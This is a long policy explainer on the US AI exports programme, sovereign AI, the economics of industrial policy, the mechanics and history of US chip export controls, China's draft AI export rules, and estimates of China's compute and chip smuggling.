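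Critics mainly worry that the government will help with sales that companies would have made anyway, such as Microsoft's in Germany. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to treat the programme as statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue regardless. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, proposed concentrating scarce money on "swing markets", strategically important countries where private companies may invest too little. The Commerce Department asked applicants to describe the foreign competition, but it named no priority countries. The newsletter writer consensusdrift, in *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, expects consortia to drift towards easy markets and officials towards deals that well-connected people want.

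The strongest case for the programme is that it helps buyers with little expertise. A health ministry in a poor country may not know which chips, cloud service and software work together, or how to borrow the money to pay for them. A ready-made package with a loan attached solves both problems, and no single supplier has much reason to assemble one. Salesforce's inclusion on the list is weak evidence of this benefit, because the company says it already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A first sale in a country where American companies had struggled would be much better evidence.

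### Sovereign AI and the dependence it brings

Many of the buyers Washington hopes to reach want sovereign AI, a goal that chip makers, especially Nvidia, have encouraged. In *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift counted roughly 50 government-backed sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China in 2024, and roughly 130, in more than 50 countries, by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Many of these projects are meant to reduce reliance on foreign technology, including American technology.

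At that summit Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, presented American technology as the way to achieve sovereignty. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) he defined sovereignty as a country owning top-quality technology and using it to help its people. He said American companies would build the infrastructure: "They build it; it's yours." He argued that countries should adopt the best available technology now and let their own companies develop alongside it, because those that wait until they can build everything themselves will fall behind. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the support available, including a new World Bank fund and the scheme to include partner countries' leading AI companies in export packages.

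His argument about speed is a good one. Few countries can make advanced chips at any price, and if a hospital waits ten years for a national AI model, its patients get no benefit from AI in the meantime. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are following roughly this path, importing American infrastructure while building up national companies, Humain and G42. Most governments could not afford to do both.

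The promise of ownership is weaker. A country that buys chips can keep using them if relations with Washington worsen, but it needs new ones every few years to stay current. Access to a closed model over the internet can end in a day. GPPi recounts that the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in summer 2026 and later lifted the restrictions. American companies mostly make money by renting out cloud services and charging for model access, and consensusdrift doubts that they want to hand over infrastructure.

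A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau cited the risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report what they do. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian company can, which is the opposite of what sovereign AI is supposed to achieve. Three months before the rule took effect, GPPi had named Indonesia and Brazil as likely targets of the exports programme.

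A country that runs its services on Chinese chips relies on Beijing for replacements, so buying from China doesn't solve the problem. Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are a partial exception because nobody can take back a model that a government has downloaded, although the developer may not release the next one. A more realistic aim than full independence is to decide which services must never stop, such as tax collection or hospitals, and make sure they can run on a second supplier or a downloaded model.

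### How six other governments compare

The table below draws on government documents and announcements: India's IndiaAI Mission and February 2026 budget; the EU's AI Continent Action Plan (April 2025); the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and compute roadmap (January and July 2025); Japan's AI Basic Plan (December 2025) and support framework for chips and AI; South Korea's National Growth Fund (2025); and the "AI Plus" guidelines of China's State Council (August 2025).

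| Government | Who pays | What companies receive | What the state expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 10,372 crore rupees ($1.2 billion) of public money over five years | Cheap time on about 38,000 shared GPUs; a tax holiday to 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve the world from Indian data centres | Models in Indian languages; data centres in India |
| EU | A target of €200 billion, €50 billion of it public | Access to public supercomputers; co-funding for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each | European models and less reliance on foreign clouds |
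| UK | Up to £2 billion of public money for compute, plus private investors | Faster planning and power connections in "AI Growth Zones"; 20 times more public compute by 2030 | Private data centres and strong British AI companies |
| Japan | More than 10 trillion yen of public support by fiscal 2030 | Subsidies and guarantees, especially for the foundry Rapidus | Advanced chips made in Japan |
| South Korea | A 150 trillion won fund over five years, half of it private | Loans and investment for AI and chip companies; GPUs for teams that build Korean models | A place among the world's top three AI powers |
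| China | State funds, banks and local governments, with no single total | Support for home-made chips and large computing clusters; demand from public bodies | AI devices and agents above 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |

India, the EU and the UK put much more weight on shared compute than the United States does, probably because they have no home-grown cloud company on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft. China puts unusual weight on adoption and sets targets for it as well as for construction. Spending also varies enormously. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the five-year budget of India's AI mission in about 15 hours. A government in India's position can therefore hope to support chosen users and niches, but not to match the leaders.

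### When support makes a country richer

The economic case for industrial policy starts with situations in which private companies invest too little on their own. This can happen because of spillovers, which are benefits that a company creates but cannot charge for. If a chip designer trains 500 engineers and 100 of them leave to start other businesses, the country gains more than the designer does. Companies may also invest too little when they fail to coordinate. A data centre company will not build on a site without power, but the power company will not run a line there until it has a customer. A government can get the project started, perhaps at little cost, by promising each company that the other will build.

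The third argument is learning by doing. Factories make fewer faulty chips as they gain experience, so a newcomer's costs are high largely because it is new. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that memory chip costs fell by about 20% each time a company's cumulative output doubled. Companies also learned from each other's production, though only about a third as much as from their own, and they learned as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones. A subsidy in one country may therefore help foreign companies almost as much as its own.

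Economists have two old tests for whether such support is worthwhile. John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that a country should protect a new industry only temporarily, and only if the industry will later survive without help. Charles Bastable, an Irish economist, added that the later gains must exceed the cost of the help. Because money now is worth more than money later, economists discount both the gains and the costs, dividing an amount in year *t* by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate.

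Suppose a country needs 200,000 AI chips a year. A foreign chip costs $20,000, and a local company can make an equally good one for $30,000. The government pays the difference for five years, which costs $2 billion a year. By then, experience has cut the local cost to $15,000, and the country saves $5,000 a chip, or $1 billion a year, for the next 15 years. The industry passes Mill's test because it no longer needs help. Whether it passes Bastable's test, which compares the savings with the subsidies, depends on the discount rate. Without discounting, it passes, with $15 billion saved for $10 billion spent. At a rate of 5%, it fails, because the savings are worth $8.1 billion today and the subsidies $8.7 billion. At 3%, it passes, with $10.3 billion against $9.2 billion.

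The economist Murray Kemp pointed out in 1960 that passing both tests is not enough to justify a subsidy. If the company itself will earn the later gains, it can borrow to cover its early losses, unless lenders refuse for some bad reason. Suppose that engineers who leave the chip company create another $100 million a year of value elsewhere in the country during those 15 years. At the 5% rate, that is worth $0.8 billion today and lifts the total gain to $8.9 billion, above the cost. Private investors would not fund the project, because the company's own gains are too small, but the country would benefit.

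The example assumes that foreign chips stay at $20,000, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in AI. If foreign makers also cut their cost to $15,000 while the local company is learning, the savings disappear and taxpayers have spent $10 billion only to match foreign costs. For most countries, this makes public spending on chip design harder to justify than spending on, say, a power line, which is useful whoever makes the chips.

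### What can go wrong

Officials may choose the wrong companies to support. The US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. Under a separate programme it lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early, in 2013. Supporters reply that a fund can do well overall despite some failures, as venture capital does. That is true, but a minister can often keep a failing project going after a venture investor would have run out of money. A government can also support companies that don't need its help. Stan wrote that the Trump administration was reportedly about to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as AI "national champions", though these companies can raise money more easily than almost anyone.

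Government support also attracts companies that want to shape its terms. GPPi argues that Commerce relies on industry for much of the strategy behind the exports programme, and that the lack of clear criteria "opens the door" to cronyism. Some discretion is legitimate because national security is hard to assess by fixed criteria. But outsiders cannot easily tell a strategic decision from a favour. A fixed list of target countries, or published reasons for each choice, would make this easier.

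Countries can also bid against each other. Suppose a chip maker will build one plant in either of two countries, and the plant is worth $3 billion to whichever gets it. Each government has reason to keep raising its offer to nearly $3 billion, at which point the winner gains almost nothing and the company collects a subsidy for a plant it would have built anyway. An agreement to cap subsidies would save both governments money. The EU's state aid rules limit such contests among its members, but no body enforces similar limits between the United States, Japan and the EU. Subsidy contests waste less where the market would otherwise build too few plants, because they add needed capacity.

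### Money pledged and money spent

Large investment figures are easy to announce at summits, but a pledge can shrink at each stage as it becomes a letter of intent, then a binding contract, then a payment. Intel's subsidy shows how long this takes. In March 2024 the US government announced grants of up to $8.5 billion for the company's factories. The final contract, in November, was for about $7.9 billion. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, and the government put the remainder toward buying shares in the company. The $389 million in letters of intent from October 2026 is at a much earlier stage.

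Some totals include private money that governments do not control. Most of Macron's €109 billion for France was to come from investors such as Brookfield, a Canadian fund manager, and the United Arab Emirates. At the Paris summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched the EU's €200 billion plan, of which companies had promised €150 billion. The Commission said its own initial funding would come from existing EU programmes.

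Pledges also look bigger when they cover many years. Around the New Delhi summit, the Indian group Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, or about $16 billion a year, and its rival Adani promised $100 billion by 2035, or about $10 billion a year. The US Commerce Department still describes Trump's 2025 agreement with Qatar as worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's annual economic output. The US trade surplus with Qatar was $2.4 billion in 2025.

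A signed deal is firmer evidence, but it doesn't show that the government caused it. The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits official lobbying with $383 billion in foreign contracts since January 2025, more than five times the figure for the same stretch of the Biden presidency. The office responsible helps exporters in every industry, so the total isn't limited to AI sales. Some of the customers would probably have bought American without the lobbying, and the total doesn't show how many.

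## How chip export controls work

The US Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, but it also decides which AI chips can be exported, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which grants or refuses export licences. If a cloud company in Shanghai ordered 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in late November 2026, Nvidia would have to classify the chip, check the buyer and convince officials that the sale met a long list of conditions before shipping any.

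### Scoring the chip

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. AI chips above a certain performance have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. The controls cover the H200 even though TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan, because the "foreign direct product" rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology or tools. Every advanced foundry depends on such technology or tools.

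Two numbers largely decide whether a chip needs a licence. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic it can do:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, a step that AI models repeat many times. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the 2 follows chip makers' convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers in binary digits. Without it, a chip would seem twice as powerful when it works with numbers half as long. If a chip can handle several lengths, its highest score counts.

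Performance density adjusts the score for the chip's size:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and BIS measures its area in square millimetres. Only silicon with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors. BIS considers density because a buyer who cannot get one large chip could connect many small ones, and would lose little if the small ones were just as efficient.

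Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. BIS doesn't count this shortcut, which leaves 989.5 trillion operations, or about 494.7 MacTOPS. The H100's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and dividing by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its scores are identical. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

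| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 |

Under the thresholds that BIS set in October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

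- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is a little below 3.2. Nvidia could arrange this easily because an AI chip has thousands of identical arithmetic units, some of which can be switched off. The H20 has the same large die as the H100 but only 15% of its TPP, and the unused area keeps the density down. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a 600-square-millimetre die, the density would have been 3.9 and the chip would have needed a licence. The company did something similar with gaming chips, which need a licence only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. Its RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, and the version it made for China scores about 4,700.

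TPP also leaves out memory. A chip running a trained model repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units often have to wait for them. The H20 reads from memory faster than the H100, so it can compete with the H100 on some of this work even though its TPP is less than one-sixth as high. Designers can tailor chips to any published threshold, and if the threshold measures only arithmetic, they can improve other aspects of performance without exceeding it.

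### Checking the buyer and the destination

BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important for AI chips is D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. Exporters need a licence to send chips as powerful as the H200 to D:5 countries, Macau and a wider set of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Since November 2026, they have also needed one to sell these chips to non-American companies in Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries.

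Sales to a company also need a licence anywhere in the world if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Without this rule, the Shanghai company could have the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Ireland, where the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement. Nvidia also has to check its customer against the rules on military users and the Entity List, BIS's register of organisations that need a licence for goods that others can buy without one.

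### Applying for the licence

Nvidia applies online and must state the order's combined total processing performance (TPP), according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site. For 10,000 H200s, that is about 158 million. BIS estimates that filing an application takes 29.7 minutes, which can't include much of the time spent gathering the evidence. BIS normally shares applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments, and officials who disagree can take the dispute to a higher committee.

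The outcome of a license application depends heavily on the review standard. Under a presumption of approval, officials approve the application unless they find a problem. Under a presumption of denial, they are expected to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, and many companies don't apply. Case-by-case review lies between the two. Until January 2026, applications to export the H200 to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year because companies now had a chance of approval.

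The limits fit particular products. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900. To get the gentler review, the exporter has to certify several things:

- **American supply.** The sale will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, and will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total exported to China and Macau will be at most 50% of what American customers have received of the same chip since it went on sale.
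- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test the chips there before export. It may test a sample that it chooses from each batch, as the law firm Pillsbury points out.
- **Users.** No military or weapons programme will use the chips, even remotely. The buyer will screen its customers, and the exporter will list any planned remote users from China and several other countries.
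- **Models.** A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

The volume limit also closes the loophole that produced the H20, at least for chips that need a licence. China may buy only half as many of a chip as American customers have bought, so the limit for a chip that Nvidia makes only for China is zero. The limit stops rising once American customers move on to newer models, because total American sales of the older chip stop growing.

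Some of the other conditions are hard to apply literally. TSMC makes the H200 with a process closely related to the one for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so when its factories are full, every H200 arguably displaces a chip that an American customer wants. An exporter could then certify that its sales don't displace American orders only if BIS reads that condition loosely. The condition on models would seem to stop anyone who rents the chips from publishing a model's weights for free download, which several Chinese developers routinely do. BIS could allow this, but then the condition would achieve little.

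The more lenient standard applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If the Shanghai company ordered the same H200s for its subsidiary in Singapore, the application would face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company can find it easier to get American chips in China than abroad.

### Paying, shipping and enforcing

When Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, he said the US government would receive 25%. The government collects this through a 25% tariff on the declared value of certain advanced chips entering the United States, not through the licence conditions that BIS published in January. Trump proclaimed the tariff the day before those conditions took effect. Nvidia has to import the chips from Taiwan first because they must be tested in the United States and exported from there.

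This roundabout route probably has a legal purpose. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export control law forbids fees for licence applications. A tariff on imports avoids both prohibitions on paper, even though the chips are only passing through the US. The payment also changes the purpose of the licence somewhat, because it doesn't reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands.

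The chips can then go to Shanghai, where BIS has less control over them. Its officials can ask to inspect the chips, but they need Beijing's cooperation to visit. BIS can fine a company that breaks the rules up to twice the value of the sale, bar it from exporting or put a foreign buyer on the Entity List. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison. These penalties deter companies that will need American goods again more than small resellers that can disappear.

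### From the first controls to the H200

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, citing the risk that China would use them for weapons, surveillance and military AI. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both criteria. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800 for China, which had comparable computing power but slower connections to other chips, so they needed no licence.

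CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, explains that in October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test that Nvidia had designed around. BIS replaced it with measures of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and Nvidia's sales of the A800 and H800 to China ended. The 2023 rule also extended license requirements to dozens of countries outside China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide.

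Exporters complained that the 2022 controls were too complex, and one warned that only a few experts could understand them. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. Others wanted more time to prepare. BIS replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and chip-making equipment.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds within months of their introduction. In December 2024, BIS tried a different approach and added the fast memory that AI chips use to the control list.

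In its last week, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. Eighteen allies and partners got the easiest terms, while embargoed countries could expect refusal. Most other countries each got a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although trusted companies could exceed it. Supporters wanted to keep the largest AI data centres in friendly countries and make buyers meet security standards. Chip makers and many governments objected that the quotas treated friendly countries with suspicion and would push them towards Chinese suppliers.

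Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not remove the rule from the regulations, which still contained an instruction about per-country TPP allocations in August 2026.

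This half-withdrawal left companies unsure which licence requirements still applied, because the diffusion rule had rewritten parts of the 2023 rule. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia may have bought Blackwell chips without a licence during this time. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences all along, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

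In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. BIS can use such letters to impose a requirement on one company without changing the published thresholds. This one referred to the speed of the chip's memory and connections, which TPP leaves out. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In August, Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Nvidia reported later that month that no published regulation required the payment.

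The April letter showed that officials can block sales of a chip designed to stay within a threshold. It also made the controls less predictable, since Nvidia had built up stock of a product that was legal to sell when it was made. Two presidents had also used the same powers for opposite purposes. The H200, which Trump approved in December 2025, has more than six times the TPP of the H20, which his own officials had considered too risky to sell freely eight months earlier.

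### Chips in one country, users in another

Until recently, instead of importing chips, the Shanghai company could rent time on H200s or newer chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre owned by a Malaysian company. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. That position makes less sense for AI than it did when the worry was that somebody might carry off a machine or its software, because a developer who trains a model remotely can download the finished model.

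The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. BIS (2026) issued it but, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself simply by not asking questions.

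"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals 758 H200s, at 15,832 each, or a little over 300 Blackwell chips, which score between 36,000 and 40,000 depending on the version. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips, so the threshold covers any serious attempt to train one but not ordinary business customers. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two connected sites.

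The licence requirement also applies to chips that have already been delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later rents a large share to a Chinese company, the operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide these applications case by case, so the rule isn't a ban. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable", which suggests some operators will dispute that they needed a licence.

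The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, because the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares Chinese shopping and social media companies a lot of disruption, but the same chips can be switched to training language models, so someone has to check how they are used. The data centre operator is the natural candidate, but it has a conflict of interest because the customer pays it.

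Another gap concerns running models. Renting 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres works well for answering users' questions, but it helps little with training, which usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Renting chips inside the United States also seems to fall outside the rule, because those chips never leave the country.

To enforce the controls abroad, Washington has threatened governments as well as companies. BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse position in the export control system. It has also tightened the checks that foundries make. A January 2025 rule, which BIS corrected a month later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled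 data-centre chip unless they have good evidence otherwise. The November rule removes some ways to rebut that presumption for designers in countries of concern. It also rescinds the diffusion rule, 18 months after the government stopped defending it.

The public can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and BIS may change it afterwards.

### Three bills in Congress

Apart from the constitutional limits, a president's officials can reverse almost everything described so far. Members of both parties want to write some of it into law. By 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three bills on chip exports, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). It still needed final votes in the House and Senate and Trump's signature.

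**The AI Overwatch Act** would bar Nvidia and other chip makers from selling chips of Blackwell quality to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already applies a presumption of denial to such sales, but the president can change that at any time, as he did for the H200. The act would remove that discretion during the ban. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so the ban would still allow the existing H200 licences. A House version introduced by Brian Mast, chair of the foreign affairs committee, would also have let Congress review large chip sales to adversaries in advance, as it does with arms sales.

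The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to tell BIS if they learn that chips have been diverted. In one verification method, a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in time. The test costs little and reveals little else about the customer, but it cannot locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected, and it fails if somebody extracts the key.

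**The MATCH Act** covers the machines that make chips. American companies already face limits on selling this equipment to China, and they complain that foreign competitors can fill some of the orders. As introduced, the act would press allied governments, chiefly the Dutch and the Japanese, to match the American limits, and would extend American rules to their companies if they did not. This makes the Dutch equipment maker ASML a target as well as Nvidia. The act would slow China's own chip production more than the other two would, but it would also strain diplomatic relations the most, because it would compel allies to cooperate.

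The defence bill is a good way to pass measures that might struggle alone, because Congress passes one every year and members rarely want to vote against it. The text of 8 December also contains acts on forests and water projects (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved separate versions by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In July, after reports that senators planned to include the three chip bills, the Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Agreement on the package came only in December, after senators had questioned Jensen Huang about whether Nvidia knew of chips being diverted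 to China.

### China's draft controls

China also restricts exports, and on 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public in papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse.

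The Chinese draft restricts knowledge, while the American rules mostly restrict hardware, where the United States and its allies are strongest. The exemptions suggest that Beijing doesn't want to lose the foreign users of Chinese downloadable models. It is more likely worried about unpublished know-how, which can leave the country when a Chinese company is sold, moves its headquarters or transfers its engineers. China has done this before, adding recommendation algorithms to its restricted list in 2020, when Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok.

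Until a final list comes into force, companies must register in advance any exports of the technologies listed in the draft, as the newsletter ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Officials will therefore learn who is exporting what before they decide which exports to restrict.

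## What chip export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters argue that the controls leave Chinese developers with fewer chips and therefore less compute, that their models fall behind American ones as a result, and that this delay is worth the lost sales and diplomatic trouble. Opponents reply that exports keep Chinese developers on American technology, fund American research and take customers away from Chinese chip makers such as Huawei. The evidence on both sides consists largely of estimates, because smuggling goes unreported and cloud companies rarely disclose who rents their chips.

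### How much compute China has

The most detailed count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026. It adds up the chips Chinese companies get by every route and converts the total into H100-equivalents, so a chip that does 8-bit arithmetic half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
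| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales figures for Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation built on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and estimates of Huawei's output |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation built on known data centres and tenders |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

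The total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have produced worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the compute that China needs to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, though the second analyst admits that both estimates could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

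H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so this count undervalues the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 to the total even though an H20 can outperform an H100 at running a trained model. The count probably overvalues other chips, because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled ones, Huawei's may not meet their specifications, and it includes chips that have since burned out.

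Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, gives a smaller share in *Geopolitics of AI*. It estimates from customs records that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States. In another Epoch AI estimate, Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share was falling. The figures differ mainly in what they count. The 5% excludes smuggled chips, and neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

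The controls probably lowered China's share of the world's compute. In November 2023, Nvidia said that China and other newly restricted countries had been supplying 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had kept buying at close to that rate, they would own far more than 5% of the world's compute. But American companies have since increased data-centre spending so quickly that China's share would probably have shrunk somewhat even without the controls.

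The controls also changed where Chinese companies get their compute. By ChinaTalk's figures, about two thirds of it still comes from foreign chips, and the largest single source was renting compute abroad, which American rules largely allowed until November 2026. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia in under two years, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ended up using the servers.

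Network delays seem less likely to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training than ChinaTalk suggests. Delays matter a great deal between the chips in a cluster, but those chips usually sit on one site. A developer in Beijing can easily wait a fraction of a second for an instruction to reach Malaysia.

### How much smugglers add

Estimates of chip smuggling have wide ranges. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales this up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the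 volume each one handles, which gives 700,000.

The assumption about detection is partly a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered rates from 10% to 80%, which can change the first estimate by a factor of up to eight. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both groups used the same model by researchers at the think tank CNAS, who estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024. One indictment, over servers from the American company Supermicro, raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

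Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. These figures should roughly match, so the gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

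The controls leak badly, but they still limit China's access to chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is only about 3% of the world's compute, and its upper bound is about 7%. The high prices that Chinese buyers pay on the grey market also suggest that they can't get as many chips as they want.

### How many chips China makes

Huawei's output is the best guide to whether China can replace the chips it cannot buy. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, the 2026 estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which means Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

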